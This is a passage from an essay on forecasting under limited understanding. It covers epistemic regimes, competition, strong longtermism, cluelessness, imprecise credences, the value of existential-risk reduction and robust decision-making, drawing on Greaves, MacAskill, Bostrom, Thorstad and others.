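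They are probably right that worldviews fill the gaps in the evidence here, but they overstate how untestable the questions are. A government can measure what a machine does without deciding whether it is "really" intelligent. Expecting AI to transform society also doesn't require believing in endless exponential growth, as they suggest it does, because progress could level off well above human ability.

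Clancy calls a period in which past patterns still hold an epistemic regime. Forecasters can learn from history within a regime, but the old data may be a poor guide once it ends. If the present regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, the chance that it lasts another *t* years is 0.98ᵗ, which is 36% for 50 years, 13% for a century and 2% for two centuries. If the annual chance is 0.2%, the chance that it lasts a century is 82%. Data from inside a regime provide little evidence about which annual figure is closer to the truth, because the regime hasn't ended yet.

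Clancy asks whether speeding up science is still a good idea. Science has long made people richer and healthier, but he considers a future in which terrorists could design viruses far deadlier than natural ones, sharply raising the yearly risk of disaster. His model suggests that if science kept bringing the benefits it has in the past, they would outweigh an increase in yearly mortality of up to about 0.15%, provided that civilisation itself was safe. If it isn't, the answer depends heavily on whose forecasts he uses. He calculates that the experts in the persuasion tournament gave a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters did.

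A regime can also end for one subject but not another. New biotechnology could make a century of health statistics useless for predicting pandemics without affecting how sulfur particles behave in the stratosphere.

### Why goals don't settle choices

Many of these outcomes depend on what somebody decides, so being able to predict decisions would help. Knowing what people want is sometimes enough. If a chess player wants to win and her opponent carelessly leaves his queen undefended, she will probably take it.

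Knowing a person's goals is much less helpful for predicting her choice when it depends on which argument she met last. Suppose a funder cares only about the good of everyone who will ever live, and works through the seven steps of the nanotechnology ladder, accepting each argument as she meets it. Someone who knows her goals perfectly, but not which step she has reached, can't predict her choice much better than chance, because four of the steps support extra funding or at least don't count against it, and three count against it. Someone who also knows the last argument she read can be almost certain what she will do.

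Part of this unpredictability comes from treating the latest argument as decisive. A funder who weighed the arguments together would make the same decision regardless of their order.

Even careful reasoners with the same goals may decide differently if they have heard different arguments. Suppose two funders start at even odds that funding is good, and each argument multiplies or divides those odds by four. By the deadline, the first has heard two arguments for funding and one against. Her odds are four to one, so she is 80% confident and pays. The second has heard one more argument against, which puts her back at 50%, so she keeps her money. Neither has made a mistake, but to predict their decisions, an observer would have to know what each had read and perhaps whom she had talked to.

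Popper's point about knowledge applies especially here. The funder can't name the argument that will change her mind next March, because if she already knew it and found it convincing, she would change her mind now. She can only estimate how likely she is to come across such an argument.

Whether an argument persuades people also depends on who makes it. Bostrom observes that no scientist checks all the primary evidence, so scientists have to judge whom to trust, partly from clues such as funding, reputation and career incentives. This is often reasonable, but it means that the same argument may persuade a minister if it comes from the Royal Society but not if it comes from a company that sells spraying equipment.

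Some choices remain easy to predict. An official who opposes spraying on principle will refuse the permit whatever she reads, though being predictable doesn't make her decision better. One who is unsure will probably ask for more research, because many different arguments support doing so.

People also react to predictions about themselves. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn why their system was supposed to fail, and change their practices to prevent it. Likewise, a forecast that a country will abandon its spraying programme could lead its parliament to protect the programme's funding, so the forecast may prove false.

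### When competition decides

Even well-informed choices may not determine the long-run outcome. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explores an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen the change.

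Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent states, or technology that favours defence so much that a community can ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

$$P(\neg G)\times P(\neg C\mid \neg G)\times P(\neg D\mid \neg G,\neg C)$$

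where G, C and D stand for government, coordination and defence. (He would reduce the result to allow for extinction and for a takeover by AI.) With probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, it is 21%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to be about 78% confident of each safeguard, even on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. That is a lot to ask, because whatever prevents a world government may well prevent strong coordination too.

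Several cases suggest that people can resist competition. Countries jointly restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them, and policed the system themselves. Many countries restrict nuclear power, and Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. But he suspects that resisting competition is unusually easy now, because people live far above subsistence and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out less efficient practices. If growth and invention eventually slow down, both protections could disappear.

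Future technology might help states trust each other, for instance by verifying treaties, or it might help them cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would appear to inspect nuclear warheads honestly while passing fakes. The winner's code would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead.

If competition decides the outcome, better worldviews among decision-makers will matter less than they seem to. But Assadi's safeguards only make choice possible. He notes that humanity would also need to know a great deal about the long-run consequences of its actions, and he leaves open whether it can know this. A world government could therefore act freely and still produce a future nobody wanted, because it misunderstood the effects of its actions.

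Worldviews can also cause competition. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. A government that thinks a race has already begun has less reason to attempt an agreement, and its rivals can see that it has less reason.

In a world ruled by competition, a forecaster could ignore what people think but would still struggle to predict what wins. Nobody could have worked out why farming would spread before someone had tried planting seeds, though the reasons are fairly clear in hindsight. It is just as hard to say now which ways of living will win with technologies that don't yet exist.

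## What limited understanding does to arguments about the long-term future

Strong longtermists think it isn't hopeless to act now for the sake of people thousands of years away, even if nobody can tell which ways of living will win out. In their view, a few present choices affect the distant future predictably enough for those effects to outweigh all the choices' effects over the next hundred years.

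### The argument and what it needs to know

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in what they consider the most important decisions today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and what career a person should choose. They judge options on the evidence available when the decision is made. Their argument has roughly six premises.

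1. *The expected number of future people is enormous.* Their main estimate is 10²⁴. Small chances of huge populations make up most of it: someone with a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way should already expect about 10³² people. This needs knowledge of the distant future, though only rough knowledge.
2. *A benefit matters equally whenever it occurs.* This is a value judgement and needs no forecast. If future welfare counted even modestly less with each passing year, the argument would fail.
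3. *The world could soon enter one of several states that last extremely long.* Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity wouldn't evolve again. Another is rule by a superintelligent AI that could copy itself and never die. This needs knowledge of distant effects, since someone has to know that the state would really last.
4. *Some of these states are much better than others.* This also needs knowledge of distant effects, because it compares lives that nobody can yet describe.
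5. *People can now change the chance of entering a better one.* The forecast here covers decades, not millennia.
6. *People should compare options by expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny.* This is a claim about rational choice.

The idea of lasting states is clever because a longtermist who uses it doesn't have to predict a chain of events over centuries. She only has to forecast which state the world will enter, and can then rely on it to last.

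For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would achieve against three threats, using their main estimate of the future population and two much lower ones. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years.

| Expected benefit of $100, in lives saved | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
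|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate of the future population, only work on AI beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They accept that no hard quantitative evidence supports either figure. The asteroid estimate is based on decades of telescope surveys, but asteroid work beats bednets only if the future population is much larger.

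The argument also applies more narrowly than its name suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and choices. An official deciding whether to build a bridge could accept all six premises and still have no reason to think about the year 3000.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Consequentialists hold that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. James Lenman objects in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that these consequences continue for as long as history does, and nobody can foresee most of them. If the unforeseeable ones are also the largest, consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right. Anyone who gives consequences some weight has a milder version of the same problem. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) introduces the objection with the story of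 Johann Kühberger, a priest who reportedly told a colleague that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why the effects of an act don't die away over time. Suppose she helps an old woman across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and so delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does over a lifetime is a further effect of helping the old woman.

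The good and bad effects also don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their sum will typically be about 100 units from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects. The old woman's safe crossing is probably worth far less than that.

Greaves answers that the effects cancel in *expectation*. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. If the two possibilities deserve equal credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so helping is better because the woman crosses safely. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

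Lenman had rejected that move because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know is that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, it seems your credence that the book is red should be 1/2 if you divide books into red and not red, but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false. But medical statisticians use something like it whenever they begin a trial without favouring any result, so she thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody can yet state it. The roadside stories match so exactly that any such version should cover them.

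Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when someone has reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be better than another's, different reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. In Greaves's bednet example, saving children may enlarge the population, or it may shrink it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population may strain the environment, or it may produce more inventions. Outside funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

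*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary does seem to depend on how hard someone has thought about a case. Someone who thinks about the roadside case for long enough may find systematic effects there too, such as an effect on how willing passers-by are to help strangers. But Greaves's account explains why most people would still feel far more confident about helping the old woman than about the effect of bednets on the year 2500.

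### When a credence is a range

Suppose an act is worth +100 if some hypothesis is true and −100 if it is false, and that doing nothing is worth 0. With credence *c* in the hypothesis, the expected value of acting is

$$100c-100(1-c)=200c-100.$$

The expected value of acting is +20 at a credence of 0.6 and −20 at a credence of 0.4. Suppose the evidence is too thin and mixed to support any single figure between 0.4 and 0.6. Many philosophers think a rational person should then have an imprecise credence, which they represent by a set of probabilities. The expected value of acting then becomes a range from −20 to +20.

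Mogensen considers a rule for such cases called maximality, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* probability in the set. Here acting is better on some and worse on others, so it is neither required nor forbidden.

This differs from an exact tie, which a bonus of 1 for acting would break. With the range, even a bonus of 10 leaves the expected value between −10 and +30, so the person may still refuse. Only a bonus above 20 would require her to act.

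Other rules give different answers. A pessimist who compares only the lowest expected values will do nothing, since 0 is better than −20. Greaves also describes a very strict rule, under which an act is permissible only if no probability in the set favours an alternative. Under that rule, neither acting nor refraining is permissible. There may also be no fact about whether acting is permissible.

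Maximality also has an awkward consequence, which Mogensen illustrates with a pair of bets. In a version with the present credences, one bet pays 110 if the hypothesis is true and loses 100 if it is false, while the other pays 110 if it is false and loses 100 if it is true. Together they guarantee a profit of 10. But each alone has an expected value between −16 and +26, so the rule lets her refuse them one after the other and give up the guaranteed profit. Mogensen grants this, but thinks the rival rules have faults at least as serious.

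Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child. He quotes a cautious estimate by Bostrom that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change of one in ten quadrillion is worth at least one life. If a donation that saves one child could also raise the risk by that much, through its effects on population or technology, the added risk could cancel the benefit. Mogensen thinks that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which the wish has the higher expected value, so someone who cares only about the total good may fund either, even though saving a life looks obviously better. He admits that he can't prove the set is that wide and appeals to intuition.

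If he is right, a donor who doubts longtermism can't justify going back to bednets by saying that they do the most good overall. She could still choose them because she cares especially about people alive today, or because she thinks she has a duty to prevent a child's death whatever happens in later centuries.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the range for their preferred projects isn't wide enough to matter. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of the corresponding claim about a single credence. This test is too easy, because it covers only whether the benefit could be tiny, and the greater worry is that it could be negative. In the nanotechnology ladder, the verdict reversed six times without anyone changing their estimate of how much the future matters. Safety research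 might similarly make AI more useful and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think such work as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is plausible for a single best estimate, but maximality permits refusing the project if it does net harm on even one probability in the set.

Philosophers also disagree about whether credences should be ranges at all. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the imprecise view is as arbitrary as the precise view it was meant to replace. Someone who can't justify 0.5 rather than 0.51 can hardly justify a lower limit of 0.4 rather than 0.41. She suggests that such people are uncertain about what to believe, and that precise probabilities can represent this uncertainty. But giving up ranges may not remove the problem of cluelessness. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*,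 gives an account of it without ranges and maintains that standard decision theory still can't handle it.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages. She would probably have overlooked the most valuable thing she could do, which was to hasten the scientific and industrial revolutions. She might have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. People today may be missing something just as important.

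DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a radical conclusion from this. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who cares impartially about all consequences has to compare whole futures, but she hasn't conceived of many of the futures that matter.
2. She can't trust her intuition to allow for them, because the evidence about what drives long-run effects is very weak and people keep discovering considerations that reverse earlier verdicts.
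3. She therefore has to estimate the value of an act with the unknown possibilities included, and hardly anything limits what that estimate could be.
4. The resulting ranges are so wide that they overlap for any two acts.
5. So she has no justification, on impartial grounds, for preferring any act to any other.

The example of the policymaker with a catch-all hypothesis illustrates the middle steps. The consequences she could name contributed +9 in favour of spraying the stratosphere, and she gave a 10% credence to everything else. Earlier, she favoured spraying because she assumed the unknown possibilities averaged zero, but DiGiovanni denies that she is entitled to assume this. If nothing justifies any particular average between −200 and +200, the unknown possibilities contribute between −20 and +20. The total then ranges from −11 to +29, so she can't determine whether spraying is better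 than not spraying.

A summary of his argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, says the argument removes only the guidance that comes from impartial concern for all consequences, so promises, fairness and care for particular people still matter.

Greaves and MacAskill had already answered a weaker form of the worry. They say that failing to think of a possibility doesn't make a decision irrational, just as lacking a piece of information doesn't. They add that people can use a catch-all to represent what they haven't thought of, and that the argument needs only a lower limit on how much good people can do, so undiscovered better options would strengthen it. This last point is right about undiscovered options, but it doesn't address an undiscovered consequence of an option they already recommend, which could lower that option's value by any amount.

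Supporters of the Effective Altruism movement took the argument seriously enough to hold a competition for critiques, and invited entrants to question DiGiovanni in *AMA*. Some critics reject ranges because they think a rational person always has a best guess, even about what she hasn't thought of, and should act on it. Others say past surprises may show which way present estimates err, so a donor can correct her estimates and act on them. That would work if past estimates had consistently erred in one direction, but Bostrom's ladder went back and forth.

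Another objection is that unawareness affects every decision. A doctor who prescribes a drug hasn't thought of all its effects either, yet nobody tells her to suspend judgement. DiGiovanni has to say where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess, and why judgements about the impartial good fall past that boundary. That's a fair demand, though the boundary can exist even if it isn't sharp. The doctor can also learn from thousands of earlier patients, while longtermists have no similar record of how decisions affected the long-term future.

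I think the most promising reply is that impartiality may not require us to weigh consequences that nobody has any basis for assessing. A person could count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live, and still set those consequences aside. She could then prefer bednets to doing nothing. But she may also have to set aside most of the far future, so this reply defends ordinary altruism better than it defends strong longtermism.

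### How fast a benefit washes out

Even someone with precise credences and a complete list of possibilities has to ask how long a benefit will last. Christian Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose an act produces a benefit worth *v* each year, and that each year there is a chance *r* of some later event that wipes out the difference the act made. If the act prevented extinction, for example, a different catastrophe might kill everyone a thousand years later. The chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is about *e*⁻ʳᵗ, so its total expected value is

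$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{v}{r}.$$

An act that brings 1 unit of benefit a year is worth 100 units if *r* is 1% and 10,000 if *r* is 0.01%. An act that brings 1,000 units immediately and nothing afterwards is therefore ten times as good in the first case and a tenth as good in the second. The two are equal when *r* is 0.1%. No one has observed a civilisation for long enough to distinguish these rates with any confidence.

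Uncertainty about *r* turns out to favour the long term. Suppose someone is 99% sure that *r* is 1%, but gives a 1% credence to its being one in a million. The expected value of the lasting benefit is then

$$0.99\times 100+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}099.$$

About 99% of this comes from a possibility she considers very unlikely. An analyst who used the average rate, just under 1%, would get about 101 and choose the immediate benefit.

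Space settlement makes the effect far stronger. If people spread from Earth at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value at stake might too. If it does, the total value is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the benefit ten thousand times larger.

Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks strong if people maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. But he also finds that, on some reasonable views of the world, nearly all of the expected value comes from those tiny probabilities.

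Many people object to gambling on tiny probabilities when lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between certainly saving a thousand lives and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but taking it almost certainly means that a thousand people die and no one is saved. Decision theorists call a theory "fanatical" if it always requires such gambles. Avoiding fanaticism causes problems too. Suppose a person starts with the certain benefit and is offered a long series of gambles, each only slightly less likely to succeed than the previous one but with a vastly larger prize. If she refuses the last gamble and her preferences are consistent, she must refuse one of the small steps, however large the prize becomes.

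Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that the relevant probabilities aren't always so small. They think a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks. They find the answer less clear for a donor who gives $10,000, whose chance is perhaps one in ten billion.

David Thorstad's doubts concern the size of the prize. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he points out that high estimates of existential risk make the future *less* valuable to save, since humanity is unlikely to last long. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives the present century, that century and those after it are worth *v*/*r* in expectation. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival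 by *fr*, so it gains

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A reduction of that size is valuable, but not astronomically valuable.

In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk in every century and 10 billion lives per century, preventing extinction saves about 50 billion future lives, 1/2,000 of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. By their method, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as the same money would save through bednets, but far short of the overwhelming advantage that strong longtermism claims.

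A longtermist can recover the astronomical value by assuming that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and only one in 100,000 in each later century, the future after this century is worth about 100,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of the present risk is then worth 2,000 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. People who accept this "time of perils" view hope that wiser institutions or settlements on other planets will make humanity safe. They may be right, but they need a forecast of risk over thousands of centuries, including risks from technologies that nobody has invented. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good enough evidence for such a forecast. Even a small credence in the time of perils would produce a large expected value, but acting on it would mean relying on small probabilities.

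### Whether ignorance favours survival

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses ignorance as an argument for protecting the future. He argues that people may be confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best futures. They should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Extinction would permanently destroy that ability. This is an appeal to option value in which the knowledge people might later gain is about what is worth wanting, rather than about a technology.

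The argument is attractive because someone can accept it without having a settled view of the good. It still depends on the claims that survivors will learn what is valuable, that they will act on what they learn, and that very bad futures don't outweigh the good ones.

The abolition of slavery is some evidence that humanity learns about value, but people judge earlier moral changes by the values they now hold. Even if values merely drifted, each generation would tend to see the changes that led to its own values as progress. Survivors might also avoid learning about value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical immortal dictator who suspects that understanding morality would change what he wants, and so takes care never to understand it.

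The same essay considers an economic reason to expect survivors to act on what they learn. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

$$U=f(x)+g(y),$$

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral goals. A tenth house adds little to the first term, but helping a tenth village may add as much to the second as helping the first did. As people become extremely rich, even those with weak moral motives should therefore spend nearly all of any further wealth on moral goals. But this doesn't show that their goals will be good ones. They might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Some selfish desires don't fade with wealth either, such as the desire to live as long as possible.

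The last claim can reverse the conclusion. Suppose survivors have an even chance of learning what is valuable and, if they learn it, an even chance of acting on it. That gives a 25% chance of an excellent future worth +100. Suppose there is also a 70% chance of a mediocre future worth +5 and a 5% chance of a terrible one, with as much suffering as the excellent future has happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, survival is worth

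$$0.25\times 100+0.70\times 5-0.05\times 100=23.5.$$

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. In this example, survival is worth 8.5 if suffering counts four times as much and −21.5 if it counts ten times as much. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that ignorance about value doesn't by itself make survival good. Judging whether it is good also requires a view about how likely terrible futures are. MacAskill expects them to be rarer than missed opportunities for good futures, and thinks improving good futures probably deserves priority, though he is far from certain.

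Survival has some extra value because survivors can change a bad future, while nobody can undo extinction. This extra value is probably smallest in the worst futures, which are likely to be terrible because the people or machines in control don't care about what is good and so wouldn't change course even though they could.

None of this weakens the ordinary case for preventing extinction, which is that extinction would kill everyone now alive. Greaves and MacAskill note that strong longtermism could hold even if the long-term future were bad on balance, because people could still try to make it less bad.

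### Is reducing existential risk the only priority?

Bostrom argues that people should protect the ability to learn and to change course, which a population could lose and still survive. People living under a world dictatorship that banned moral inquiry, for example, would have lost it. The definition of existential risk covers that case but not smaller permanent losses, which Forethought's writers think matter a great deal.

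Their target is a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. To test it, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of an act into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With *x* for the act and *b* for doing nothing useful,

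$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

The first term is the value the act adds by making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value it adds by improving the future that follows.

Suppose that small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, removing the extinction risk contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the loss of value contributes 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Maxipok therefore recommends the government even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

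Maxipok would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, because avoiding the worthless ones would then be the only way to gain much. Bostrom has suggested something like this, reasoning that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. The dictator who avoids moral knowledge is a counterexample, and so is a galaxy divided between groups with different values, which might achieve half of what was possible.

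Another defence of Maxipok is that value may have a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy, free people lived in peace on a restored Earth, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this society may already be close to the best possible. The Forethought essay takes that intuition seriously but rejects it as a basis for Maxipok, partly because people should be uncertain which moral view is right. If some plausible views have no such ceiling, a future that is nearly perfect on one view may achieve very little of the possible value on another.

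MacAskill estimates that humanity has an above 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, but he expects the future that follows to be less than 10% as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every future that avoids such a loss as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

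The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures were on average half as good as the best, the ratio would fall from 36 to 4, and if they were 90% as good, it would be less than a half. MacAskill also compares only the size of the problems, not how easy they are to solve. If $1 billion could remove 1% of the risk, it would gain 0.02% of the best future's value. Another $1 billion would have to close about one part in 3,600 of the gap in quality to match that. Closing even that small a share would require knowing which laws or values would last, and whether they were the right ones. MacAskill regards this difficulty as the best objection to his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance.

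Preventing extinction has an advantage over other ways of influencing the long-term future, because extinction is clearly permanent. Someone who campaigns for particular rights for digital minds, or for a particular way of dividing up space, has to predict both how long the rules will last and what effects they will have. The Forethought essay argues that AI could soon make some institutions and distributions of power effectively permanent. That would keep the effects of such choices from fading, but it would also make mistakes permanent.

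MacAskill's own proposal avoids some of this difficulty. He says people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a detailed vision now would be a great mistake. He wants a society that has little existential risk, includes many moral views, keeps most possibilities open, and can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Bostrom's argument from ignorance supports a similar aim. The two would still disagree about the world government if Bostrom applied Maxipok strictly, because that government removes the risk of extinction but leaves people less free to discover what else they might want.

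## Deciding so that later understanding can correct the choice

Someone who doesn't know what the best future looks like can still try to make choices that better-informed people could later correct. Philosophers, policy analysts and engineers have proposed several ways to do this. All of them depend on some present beliefs, so it matters which beliefs those are and what happens if they are wrong.

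### Bostrom's advice

Near the end of his talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom asks what people should do if they suspect they are still missing decisive arguments. He offers six tentative suggestions. One is the correction for overconfidence described earlier, and the other five concern how to act.

He advises against hasty action, especially action that can't be undone. This helps with every kind of gap and error, because whoever discovers the mistake can still do something about it. But the decision-maker has to recognise which acts are irrevocable. The minister with two files might have thought she was signing a permit that parliament could let lapse. The advice also doesn't tell her what to do when refusing is irrevocable too.

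He also recommends paying for more analysis to find the considerations that an incomplete worldview leaves out. This remedy depends on researchers finding them in time and on the decision-maker weighing them sensibly. A funder who treats each new argument as decisive gains little from a bigger research budget, because she will change her mind more often.

Bostrom suggests that someone whose plans for the whole future keep reversing should give more weight to nearer and more convenient goals until her thinking settles. A minister who can't tell whether spraying the stratosphere would help people in 2500 could concentrate on the next few harvests. This seems reasonable for small choices, but for a programme that commits people for a century, it means ignoring the long-term effects that made the decision hard.

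His most ambitious suggestion is to build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more attention to how people use their powers than to how many they have. To see what would help, he looks for "signposts", quantities that people can easily recognise and have good reason to want more or less of. "Maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because nobody can see whether a particular act contributes to it. The number of people in a room also fails because, although it is easy to count, there is no good reason to increase it.

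In 2014 he tentatively wanted more international cooperation, faster research on controlling AI and slower progress in computer hardware. He couldn't decide about economic growth. He wasn't even sure about preventing medium-sized disasters, because a disaster that people survive might lead them to adopt better safeguards.

These guesses are advice for people who distrust their worldview, but they depend on Bostrom's view of the dangers and can reverse when that view changes. He wanted slower hardware because he thought faster computers would leave less time to prepare for powerful AI. But he says that someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity soon might want AI as quickly as possible.

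### A parliament of moral theories

More analysis may uncover missing facts, but a person can also be wrong about what is valuable. Bostrom suggests handling this possibility with an imaginary parliament. The person assigns each moral theory a probability, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and the person does what they would agree on.

Suppose the minister gives 60% to the view that people matter equally whenever they live, and 40% to the view that a government should put living people first. She has to decide whether to pay for a reserve fund that would prevent spraying from stopping suddenly in a later century, and whether to compensate farmers who lose their rains now. The equal-concern delegates want the fund and would rather not spend money on compensation. Getting their way is worth 10 points to them on the fund and 2 on compensation.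 The present-first delegates want the opposite, and getting their way is worth 2 points to them on the fund and 10 on compensation.

Under majority rule, the equal-concern delegates would win both votes and the others would have no influence. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord discuss a way to avoid this in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle each question, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. From the lottery, the equal-concern delegates expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points, and the others expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If they trade, the minister approves both the fund and the compensation, and each side gets 10.

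The trade doesn't require anyone to decide how many points on one theory's scale equal a point on the other's. The parliament also limits the influence of theories with enormous stakes. A theory with 1% of the minister's credence gets 1% of the delegates, even if its stakes are a million times larger than the other theory's. If she instead multiplied each theory's stakes by its probability, that theory could settle every question.

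Bostrom calls the parliament a metaphor and thinks it is unlikely to recommend anything totally crazy. Whether that holds depends on which theories have delegates. A thoughtful European in 1700 might have included several schools of Christian ethics and nobody who cared about the suffering of farm animals. The minister's present worldview determines how many delegates each theory gets, and a theory that no one has conceived gets none. The parliament therefore protects her from relying entirely on one familiar theory, but not from a mistake that all the familiar theories share.

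### Small regrets in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes (2003) apply a similar idea to uncertainty about facts. They study what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the results. Under those conditions, they think governments should look for a robust policy instead of the best policy for the most likely future. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across many plausible futures and by several standards of value.

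A collection of essays from 1893 predicted what American life would be like in the 1990s. One contributor foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmissions. Another expected that three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the writers forecast well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones, so a planner would have done better to prepare for several of the futures they described than to pick one.

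Robust decision-making begins with a list of possible policies and unknowns, which a computer combines into hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analysts look for a policy that does fairly well in most of them, then have the computer search for scenarios in which it fails. They revise the policy and search again. At the end, they tell the decision-makers which scenarios the policy still fails in, so that they know the risks if they accept it.

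To compare policies, they use regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of a policy *j* in a future *f* is the difference between the best result that any available policy would have achieved there and the result of *j*:

$$\text{regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'} v(j',f)-v(j,f)$$

*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a trial case on how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over a century. No fixed policy was robust, and a policy that could change did much better. It set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted taxes and rules every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high (the "safety valve"). Lempert and colleagues say the model was too simple to support real policy, but the result is plausible, because people who can adjust a policy don't need it to suit every future from the start, as long as they learn in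 time which future they are in.

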